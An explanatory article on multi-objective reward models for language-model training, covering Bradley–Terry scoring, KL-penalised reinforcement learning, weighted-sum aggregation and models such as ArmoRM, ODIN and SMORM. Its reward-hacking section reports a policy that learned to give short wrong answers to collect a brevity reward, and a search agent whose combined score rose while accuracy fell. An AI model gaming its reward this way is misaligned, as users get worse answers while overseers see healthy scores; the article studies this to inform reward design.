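# Multi-objective and weight-averaged reward models, and the limits of adding criteria together

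## What does it mean to combine several criteria in one reward?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is meant to be higher for better answers. Developers use this number in the later stages of training a language model to make good answers more frequent and bad ones rarer. The language model being trained is called the policy in this setting, because it can be treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

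Judging one reply better than another usually involves several qualities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that should be honest, harmless and helpful, with a reward model that compares two replies on all of these. A reply can be harmless but useless, or helpful but far too long, so someone has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Annotators often do this implicitly when they mark the better of two replies, and the reward model learns their choice without their reasons. The alternative is to score each quality, or criterion, separately and combine the scores with an explicit rule. The usual rule multiplies each score by a fixed number and adds the results. However, people may want things from an answer that such a sum cannot express, and training will still push the policy to increase the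 sum.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator, human or AI, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between them into a probability. Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer a in about 82% of comparisons. The prediction would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if a scored 3 points higher than b.

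Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose a and 1.70 if the annotator chose b, so a verdict that contradicts the scores changes the parameters more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common architecture, a language model with a small linear layer on top. This layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs the score.

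Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 100 to both answers' scores doesn't change any prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in the penalised training described below. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt can't be compared with a 3 on another. Moving all of a criterion's scores on a prompt up or down by a constant doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the answers, because every answer's total changes by the same amount. However, it does change which answers pass a rule like "the safety score must be at least 3".

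When annotators have rated answers on an absolute scale instead of comparing them, developers can train the model to predict the ratings directly, one for each attribute if there are several, and then reduce the predictions to one number (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Some scores need no learned model, because a program can check a final answer against the known solution, run unit tests on code, or count tokens.

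### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a reward is best-of-N selection. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This process doesn't change the policy. Doubling every score doesn't affect the selection, because the same answer still scores highest.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy by sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Without restraint, this leads to what Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov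 and colleagues give a second reason for restraint. A learned reward is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from them.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy π then maximises

(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

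The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy gives. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference policy would hardly ever give. For this objective one can write the best policy down exactly:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

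where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Call the distribution on the right π*. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, namely zero, only when π equals π*.

The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure from the reference. Take a prompt with just two possible answers, to which the reference policy gives 80% and 20%, and let the rarer one score 1 and the other 0. With β = 5 the rarer answer rises to only 23%. With β = 1 it reaches 40%, with β = 0.5 it reaches 65%, and with β = 0.1 it takes up practically everything. (Real training only approximates the formula, since the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution and the optimiser may not find it.)

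If r is a sum of several criterion scores, each with its own multiplier, then exp(r/β) is a product with one factor for each criterion. Each criterion separately makes an answer more or less likely, and its multiplier divided by β determines how strong that effect is. Doubling all the multipliers is therefore the same as halving β.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four scores 1, its advantage is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. Doubling all the scores doesn't change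 these advantages, just as it doesn't change which answer best-of-N selection picks. Lambert notes that standard GRPO also applies a KL penalty, in the training loss rather than in the reward.

### From several scores to one number

All of these procedures need a single number for each answer. With K criteria there is instead a list of scores, the vector (R₁, …, R_K), and something has to turn it into one reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, call any function that does this an aggregation rule. The commonest is the weighted sum,

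R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

in which each w is a fixed coefficient. (Papers tend to call these numbers weights, a word that also denotes the parameters of a network; "coefficient" avoids the clash.) There are others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists, besides the plain sum, a sum of scores first brought to a common scale, a strict order of priority in which lower criteria only break ties, and the maximisation of one score subject to limits on the rest.

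The coefficients do real work. Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. Answer A is accurate and careful but runs to a page. Answer B is short and slightly less precise. A reward model scores both from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

| | Correct | Safe | Brief | Sum with 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Sum with 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
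| Answer B | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

For the same answers and scores, A wins by 0.9 with the first set of coefficients and B wins by 0.7 with the second. If the coefficient for safety stays at 0.3 and the other two share the remaining 0.7, the ranking flips when brevity's share passes roughly 0.21, a point that has no special significance in the data.

Coefficients are best read as ratios, which set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. Under the first set, one point of correctness counts as much as six points of brevity; under the second, it counts as much as one and a third. The ratio is the same for every answer, so a wrong answer earns as much for being short as a right one does. Many people would not accept these trade-offs if they saw them written out.

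People may also disagree about how to weigh the criteria. Combining their judgements is a different problem from combining criteria, because one person can have several criteria and people can disagree even when there is only one. Disagreement is common. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons resolves these disagreements by a voting rule that nobody chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, this rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative.

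Some comparisons need no coefficients. If the example included an answer C with scores of 6, 7 and 8, B would be at least as good on every criterion and better on two. Anyone who cares only about these three criteria would have no reason to pick C, and no weighted sum with positive coefficients would rank it first. Choosing between A and B does require coefficients, because each beats the other on at least one criterion. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes for which improving one criterion means doing worse on another. Among these three answers, it consists of A and B. The same idea applies to policies if each is described by its average score on every criterion. Training with one set of coefficients yields one policy, so a developer who wants to see the available compromises has to compare several policies.

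### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A policy on the Pareto front can still be bad, because the scores are only stand-ins for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a higher reward while getting worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. In a formal definition by Skalse and co-authors, which Li and colleagues restate, a reward R and a true standard R* form a hackable pair if some policy earns, on average, more R but less R* than another. This condition is weak, because training might never reach either policy. For combined rewards, Li and colleagues also require that one of the two policies be the one that maximises the combined reward, since that is the policy training is meant to find.

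In their opening example, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one point for an answer under 200 tokens. One prompt asks for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained on correctness alone answered correctly in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards replied in 8 tokens that the answer was 1. Both replies earn one point in total. A short correct reply would have earned two, but a guess always earns the point for brevity, while an attempt to solve the problem sometimes fails. The Pareto front doesn't help to choose between the two replies either, because each beats the other on one criterion.

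The brevity score in this example accurately measured the reply's brevity. In the more familiar kind of reward hacking, a single learned score contains an error and the policy exploits it. Lambert's examples are verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score when repeated. With several criteria, adding the scores together can cause the failure even when each score is accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in a search agent trained on a weighted sum. The agent's scores for grounding, cost and redundancy improved while its share of exactly right answers fell, and the overall training score looked healthy throughout.

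### Scores, reward models or policies

So far the things being combined have been scores. The literature also combines networks, by averaging their parameters number by number, and it does this to reward models as well as to policies. The three operations sound alike and happen at different places:

```
Combining scores
  answer → several scores → aggregation rule → one reward → one policy

Combining reward-model parameters
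  several reward models → average their parameters → one reward model
  → one reward → one policy

Combining trained policies
  reward 1 → policy 1 ┐
                      ├→ average their parameters → one policy
  reward 2 → policy 2 ┘
```

The first operation keeps the scores separate until a rule combines them, so that rule can take any form, such as a sum, a minimum or a condition. A prediction ensemble is also an example of this operation. It keeps several reward models separate and averages their output scores, usually because each model is an imperfect estimate of the same quality and their errors may partly cancel. The arithmetic looks identical to that used to trade correctness against brevity, but the purpose is different.

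The second operation, weight averaging, averages the parameters of several reward models to produce one network with a single output, so the reward no longer shows where the original models disagreed. The network's score is generally not the average of the original models' scores, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

The third operation, interpolating policies, takes place after reinforcement learning has trained each policy on its own reward, so it doesn't require a combined reward. A developer can change the proportions of the mixture without training again, whereas changing the coefficients in a weighted sum requires a new training run. Li and colleagues cite work on all three operations. They group weight-averaged reward models with remedies for flawed rewards, and interpolated policies with methods for serving several objectives.

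## How does one model score several criteria and turn them into one number?

A model that scores several criteria is usually one language model with a linear layer on top that has an output for each criterion. All the outputs use the same internal state, so a single pass through the network produces every score that the aggregation rule combines. If a developer instead trained separate reward models for criteria such as correctness and safety, each would need its own copy of a large language model.

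### Learning from ratings

Training such outputs requires answers that annotators have rated on each criterion, such as those in the public dataset HelpSteer. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer's answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, has about 20,000 answers rated on the same five attributes.

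Let h be the language model's internal state at the last token of the answer, written as a list of numbers. The score for criterion k is

r_k = v_k · h

where v_k is a list of parameters that belongs to that output alone. Training minimises the squared error between the scores and the annotators' ratings t:

(r₁ − t₁)² + (r₂ − t₂)² + … + (r_K − t_K)²

Suppose annotators gave an answer 3, 4, 4, 2 and 1 on the five attributes and the model predicted 2.5, 3.5, 4, 2 and 2. The squared errors add up to a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The verbosity output changes most because it contributes most of the loss. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, this loss depends on the scores themselves, so a predicted correctness of 3 means roughly that annotators would rate the answer's correctness 3. This makes threshold rules usable if annotators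 apply the scale the same way to easy and hard prompts.

Many developers have ratings but convert them into comparisons before training. UltraFeedback is a large dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. Developers binarise it by pairing answers to the same prompt and marking the one with the higher overall or average rating as the winner. Wang and colleagues point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Training directly on the ratings with squared error would instead push the model to score the first pair four points apart and the second pair one point apart. The label also omits which criteria the winner did better on, so an answer that won on honesty but lost on instruction following gets the same label as one that won on both.

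It is less clear how much this lost information matters. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists relevant results from earlier work. One baseline keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but adds a margin, so that the preferred answer has to outscore the other by more when the recorded difference in reward is larger. The models were tested on RewardBench, which measures accuracy as the share of answer pairs where a model gives the known better answer a higher score. Adding the margin raised a small Gemma model's accuracy by about 2 points with both 40,000 and 400,000 training comparisons. It lowered a larger Mistral model's accuracy by 5.7 and 1.8 points respectively.

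Ratings are also harder to get than comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that careful human ratings are expensive, while ratings by language models carry those models' biases. As evidence, they note that their Gemma model scored higher on RewardBench with the 20,000 human-rated answers of HelpSteer2 (55.8) than with 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4 (50.6). But their Mistral model scored higher with GPT-4's ratings (76.3) than with the human ratings (66.0), so a large number of machine ratings can be the better choice.

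### ArmoRM's nineteen outputs

Wang and colleagues' model, ArmoRM, pools ratings from eight datasets and predicts 19 criteria. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback supply five criteria each. Another five, such as readability and style, concern code. One labels answers as safe or unsafe, and three are overall ratings from other datasets. The eighth dataset, on mathematics, adds examples to one of UltraFeedback's criteria.

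The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones, and an answer from HelpSteer trains only HelpSteer's five outputs. Some criteria are near-duplicates. For example, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, but HelpSteer's came from human annotators and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, under different instructions. ArmoRM keeps them as separate outputs.

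ArmoRM is built on Llama-3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model in an earlier project. Wang and colleagues froze the language model and fitted only the linear layer. Because h is then fixed for a given answer, fitting the 19 outputs is ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU. All 19 scores are linear functions of h, a state that the earlier training had shaped to predict overall preference.

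### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the outputs turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. A sum with non-negative coefficients would inherit this tendency and favour long answers. ArmoRM therefore corrects each score with the output trained on HelpSteer's verbosity ratings, r_v:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_v

Wang and colleagues choose λ_i to make the correlation between r′_i and r_v zero on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the solution is λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_v) / Var(r_v), the slope of the line that best predicts r_i from r_v. If a criterion's score rises by 0.6 on average when the verbosity score rises by 1, λ_i is 0.6. ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, so there is no such formula and λ_i has to be found numerically.

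The reward is a weighted sum of the corrected scores, with coefficients g_i that are never negative and add up to 1. Multiplying out gives

R = Σ g_i · (r_i − λ_i · r_v) = Σ g_i · r_i − (Σ g_i · λ_i) · r_v

Verbosity is itself one of the 19 criteria, so r_v also occurs in the first sum, with the coefficient g_v. For verbosity the correction requires λ_v = 1, because any other value would leave a multiple of r_v, which correlates perfectly with r_v. The g_v terms then cancel:

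net coefficient of r_v = g_v − g_v · 1 − Σ_{i≠v} g_i · λ_i = − Σ_{i≠v} g_i · λ_i

The net coefficient of verbosity is negative whenever the coefficients g fall mainly on criteria that rise with verbosity, as most criteria do. In an example with three criteria, g is 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.1 for verbosity, and λ is 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.5 for correctness. The net coefficient of verbosity is then −(0.6 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5) = −0.57. Someone who looked only at the g values would think verbosity counted slightly in an answer's favour.

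The negative coefficient offsets the advantage that verbose answers get through the other outputs, but it may offset too much or too little once a policy writes answers unlike those in UltraFeedback. It also acts on a predicted verbosity rating, which may not track token count closely.

### A gate that sets the coefficients

Wang and colleagues consider one fixed set of coefficients too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, they argue, and for little when someone wants help with a mathematics problem. ArmoRM therefore computes the coefficients with a gate, a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The language model processes text from left to right and has to pass through this state anyway, so the gate adds almost no cost. A softmax turns the gate's raw outputs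 z into coefficients:

g_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Two answers to the same prompt get the same coefficients, because the gate's input doesn't include the answer. For any one prompt, the reward is still a weighted sum and has the same limits. Other designs let the answer affect the mixture. In *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for robot control, the gate takes in the whole sequence of the robot's states and actions, so two attempts at the same task can get different coefficients. However, that gate mixes four unnamed components meant to capture annotators' differing standards, so its coefficients can't be read as the importance of any criterion.

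Training the gate takes comparisons. Wang and colleagues froze everything else and used about a million pairs from ten datasets, with the loss

−log σ(s · (R(a) − R(b)))

for a pair in which annotators preferred a. The multiplier s, which also changes in training, starts at 100. It is there because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the coefficients add up to 1, which keeps differences in reward small. A difference of 0.03 would give a predicted preference of only 51%, but multiplying it by 100 gives 95%.

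Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 higher on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on safety. With coefficients of 0.5 each, its reward is 0.05 higher than the other answer's. With 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the lead grows to 0.14 and the training loss falls. Over many pairs, the gate learns to give larger coefficients to the criteria whose scores agree with annotators' choices on similar prompts. The coefficients therefore reflect what annotators chose, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer on some kind of prompt, the gate can reproduce that tendency by giving more weight to any score that still correlates with length on those prompts.

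### ArmoRM on the benchmarks

The model's 2024 results on RewardBench were impressive for its size. The overall score is a weighted average of five categories, and the last, a group of older test sets, has half the weight of each of the others.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM with gate, 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
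| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| Nemotron-4 trained on HelpSteer2, 340B | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 |

ArmoRM took its frozen language model from the Bradley–Terry model in the second row. It scored 11.7 points higher than that model on difficult chat and 10.9 points higher on reasoning, but slightly lower on ordinary chat. ArmoRM nearly tied with Nemotron, a model over forty times as large, partly because the overall average includes older test sets. Without them, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and Nemotron 92.0.

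These numbers don't measure how much the gate contributes. ArmoRM also has the 19 rated criteria and the verbosity correction, and its training used a lot of additional data. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a model that combines the same 19 outputs with fixed coefficients, so any part of the 5.4-point gain over the Bradley–Terry model could come from these other features or the additional data.

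RewardBench also doesn't separate good judgement from a preference for a certain style. A newer benchmark, RM-Bench, varies the style deliberately. In its easy pairs, the better answer is detailed and the worse one is concise, and in its hard pairs this is reversed. In its normal pairs, both answers have the same style but differ in key information. Zhang and colleagues compared nine open reward models on RM-Bench. ArmoRM came eighth with an average of 67.8, although it was fifth among the same nine on RewardBench. The nine averages ranged only from 67.4 to 70.1, so the rank means little. With its verbosity correction in place, ArmoRM was right on 82.5% of the easy pairs but only 50.1% of the hard ones, about what guessing would give.

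Most of the nine models had the same problem. The 340B Nemotron model, which also scores multiple criteria, did best on hard pairs, with 56.1%. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a single output scored 46.6% on those pairs, but it beat ArmoRM on RewardBench by 93.1 to 90.4 (excluding the older test sets). So by 2025, a model no longer needed separate criteria to score high on RewardBench.

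### Giving length its own output

ArmoRM removes verbosity from outputs that are already trained. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the separation into training. Their reward model has two outputs, one for quality (q) and one for length (l), and it learns from ordinary comparisons without any ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum q + l, so the two outputs together have to account for annotators' choices. A second loss term divides the work between them:

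|corr(q, L)| − corr(l, L)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when q has no correlation with length and l correlates with it perfectly. A third term, |v_q · v_l|, pushes the two outputs' parameter lists towards right angles, which encourages them to use different features of the internal state. (A quality output with all its parameters at zero would satisfy the extra terms too, so Chen and colleagues normalise the parameter lists to rule this out.) After this training they discard the length output, and the policy is rewarded for quality alone.

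They tested the method with Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and about 22,000 training examples from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. Kendall's correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.422 between reward and length in an ordinary reward model, but only 0.008 between the quality output and length. Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Always picking the longer answer would have been nearly as accurate, since annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

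Chen and colleagues also split the test pairs by which answer was longer:

| | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% correct | 39.3% correct |
| ODIN's quality output | 82.4% correct | 45.4% correct |

When annotators preferred the shorter answer, ODIN's quality output was still wrong more often than right. With the columns weighted 66 to 34, it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66%. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the excess over the annotators' rate, even though its quality output had almost no correlation with length.

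This is probably because the correlation pools answers to many prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 20 and 40 tokens and score 2 and 3, and two answers to another prompt have 200 and 220 tokens and also score 2 and 3. The longer answer scores higher for both prompts, but the correlation over all four answers is only 0.11. Training a policy depends on how answers to the same prompt compare, so a pooled correlation near zero does little to keep the policy from learning to favor longer answers. ArmoRM's λ_i has the same weakness if the correlation on UltraFeedback also pools prompts.

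Even this partial separation helped the policies. GPT-4, which served as the judge, also tends to favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar average lengths. They trained the policies with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, under many settings. When answers averaged more than 210 tokens, policies trained on the quality output beat those trained on an ordinary reward model. Eight students who compared answers of matched average length also preferred ODIN's. Subtracting a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning brought a smaller improvement. The paper suggests this is partly because a penalty proportional to length can remove only a linear relationship between length and reward.

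### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues suspect that other biases besides length are worth separating out. Their model, SMORM (ICLR 2026), uses a shared language model with one output for overall preference and one for each rated criterion. Its loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons to the squared error on a set of ratings, and the two sets needn't contain the same prompts. ArmoRM also used both kinds of data, but its ratings affected only the final layer, while SMORM's ratings also change the language model. For the final score, a developer can use the overall output, the mean of the criterion outputs, or the average of the two.

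The paper offers a theoretical link between the two losses. Its starting point is that the logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so

|σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b| / 4

If the predicted difference between two answers' scores is off by 0.4, the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other is off by at most 0.1. A model that scores answers accurately therefore also predicts comparisons accurately.

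One theorem then relates the overall output r_s to the mean of the criterion outputs r_m:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

Here c is positive if better-rated answers also tend to win comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues assume. They conclude that a high overall score guarantees a decent level on the rated criteria. But the guarantee weakens as ε grows. If both scores lie between 0 and 1 and c is 0.5, then ε = 0.5 makes the inequality true of every answer, even if the two scores are unrelated. The theorem doesn't establish that ε is small, and one answer can have a higher guaranteed minimum for r_m than another without having a higher r_m.

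According to a second theorem, joint training gives both kinds of output a lower expected error than training either alone, because each dataset adds information about the parameters they share. This holds in the limit of large datasets and assumes that one setting of those parameters is right for both. If the raters and the people who made comparisons had different standards, the additional data could make the scores less accurate. The evidence for joint training therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

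The main experiments test what happens when a policy trains on prompts from a different source than the reward model's. Zhang and colleagues trained small Gemma reward models on the comparisons in Skywork80K and on the HelpSteer2 answers that also appear there. They then trained a Gemma policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback. They measured quality with a "gold" reward model, a 7B model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They also tried best-of-N selection with N up to 405.

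With ODIN's quality output as the reward, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-N but fell during PPO. Averaging the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, raised the gold score steadily in both settings. Under best-of-N, however, the average did worse than the comparison model alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the ratings model. SMORM reached the highest gold scores in both settings. Its overall output did about as well alone as when combined with the criterion outputs, so the ratings helped during training even if the criterion scores went unused afterwards.

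The set-up limits this result. The listed PPO settings include no KL penalty, which makes reward hacking more likely than in ordinary practice, and the gold model is also a learned reward model with its own biases. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward models based on Mistral 7B, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model showed no clear hacking, although SMORM still did better. A separate check used GPT-4o as the judge, with reward models and policies trained on the same source of prompts. The SMORM-trained policy won 75.7% of the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry-trained policy won 23.8%.

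Joint training also made the criterion outputs much more accurate. When Mistral 7B was trained on both 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings, the mean of its criterion outputs scored 79.9 on RewardBench and 64.4 on RM-Bench. A model trained on the ratings alone scored 66.0 and 52.0.

A 7B model roughly tied with a 70B one, scoring 89.0 to 88.8, though the paper claims that the smaller model outperforms the larger. The smaller model scored higher on ordinary chat, 95.0 to 91.3, and lower on safety and reasoning. Both models had HelpSteer2's ratings, but the smaller one also had the 40,000 comparisons. Matching a model ten times its size is still a good result for the method.

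This 7B model used a gate like ArmoRM's, so its results are the closest available to the missing test of the gate. With the same base model and the same two datasets, a plain mean of the criterion outputs scored 79.9 and the gate scored 89.0. The largest gain was on difficult chat, from 61.8 to 80.5. But a plain mean gives verbosity as much credit as correctness, which hardly anyone would choose. A single fixed set of coefficients, fitted to the same comparisons, might recover much of the gain, but neither group's RewardBench results include one. There is therefore good evidence that learned coefficients beat equal ones, but little evidence that they need to vary with the prompt.

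### What a named output measures

Wang and colleagues present separate outputs as a way to make reward models interpretable. If 60% of an answer's score came from its length, a developer could see this and change the coefficients. Each criterion contributes g_i · (r_i − λ_i · r_v), and these contributions add up exactly to the reward. But an output labeled "correctness" may not measure correctness. An annotator who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, and outputs that share one internal state can easily reflect the same general impression.

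The three kinds of pairs in RM-Bench allow a test. Zhang and colleagues measured, for each output, how much higher the better answer scored than the worse one on average. They did this for a model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings alone and for SMORM:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings alone** | | | | | |
| Same style | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
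| Better answer detailed | −0.11 | −0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Better answer concise | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| **SMORM** | | | | | |
| Same style | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Better answer detailed | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Better answer concise | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.33 |

An output that measured correctness should be positive in all three conditions. In the model trained on ratings alone, the correctness output is zero when the styles match and otherwise favours the concise answer by 0.32, whether or not that answer is better, so on these pairs it measured concision. The complexity output distinguished detailed answers from concise ones, while the verbosity output barely did. These figures are averages of widely scattered values, so they describe a tendency that individual pairs may not follow.

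In SMORM the correctness output is almost the same in all three conditions, at 0.43 or 0.44, as it should be. The verbosity output is higher for the concise answer in both conditions where the styles differ, which is backwards unless the published figures reverse its sign. This matters for another of Zhang and colleagues' findings, which relies on scores from SMORM itself. They report that a policy trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model improved only in complexity and verbosity, while a policy trained on SMORM improved on all five criteria. The second policy was therefore scored by the same model used to train it.

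ODIN's "quality" output has a similar problem. It is trained to capture whatever explains annotators' choices apart from length, so any preference they have for confident wording or heavy formatting would still affect the score. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on length and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

Coefficients can mislead about how much each criterion matters, even when the outputs are sound. If the scores from ArmoRM's two helpfulness outputs always rose and fell by the same amounts, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the ranking of answers, however the gate split it. The gate could then give one of them a coefficient of zero even when helpfulness was important for the prompt. A large coefficient can also have little effect if all the answers score nearly the same on that criterion.

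## Why can a criterion's influence differ from its coefficient?

A criterion's influence on a weighted sum depends on its coefficient, how widely its scores vary, and whether they rise or fall with the scores of other criteria. How widely the scores vary depends partly on their units.

### Units and spread

Models that learn from ratings inherit the annotators' scale, but models that learn from comparisons have no such scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt, and the size of these differences reflects how consistently annotators agree. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference gives

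r(a) − r(b) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that an annotator prefers a.

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on judgements of brevity and another on judgements of correctness. Perhaps 95% of annotators agree on which of two answers is shorter, which puts the answers' brevity scores 2.94 apart. On a hard medical question, perhaps only 60% pick the more correct answer, which puts the correctness scores 0.41 apart. With equal coefficients, brevity then counts about seven times as much as correctness in comparing the answers, although nobody decided that it matters more. The gap between scores also depends on how long training lasts. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so the scores can keep growing until training stops.

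Suppose two uncorrelated criteria both have coefficients of 1, but their scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 across the policy's answers. The first contributes 4 to the variance of the sum and the second 0.25, or 94% and 6% of the total. The sum has a correlation of 0.97 with the first criterion and 0.24 with the second, so ranking answers by the sum is almost the same as ranking them by the first criterion alone. The second would need a coefficient of 4 to contribute equally.

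Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, ran into this problem when they trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward, between 0 and 1, measured how many of the policy's other answers agreed with a given answer. The other measured the policy's confidence in its own words, on a scale that depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the gradient (the direction in which training changes the parameters), and accuracy suffered.

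### The covariance rule

The variance calculation describes how a sum ranks answers at one moment. A similar calculation predicts which criteria will improve as training continues. A small step of the penalised training described earlier, with the current policy as the reference, multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηR) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here R is the combined reward and η is a small number that plays the role of 1/β. If E denotes the average over the current policy's answers, the new average score on criterion k is

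E_new[r_k] = E[r_k · exp(ηR)] / E[exp(ηR)]

For small η, exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR. Substituting this and dropping terms in η² gives

E_new[r_k] ≈ E[r_k] + η · (E[r_k · R] − E[r_k] · E[R])

The expression in brackets is the covariance of r_k and R, so

change in the average of r_k ≈ η · Cov(r_k, R)

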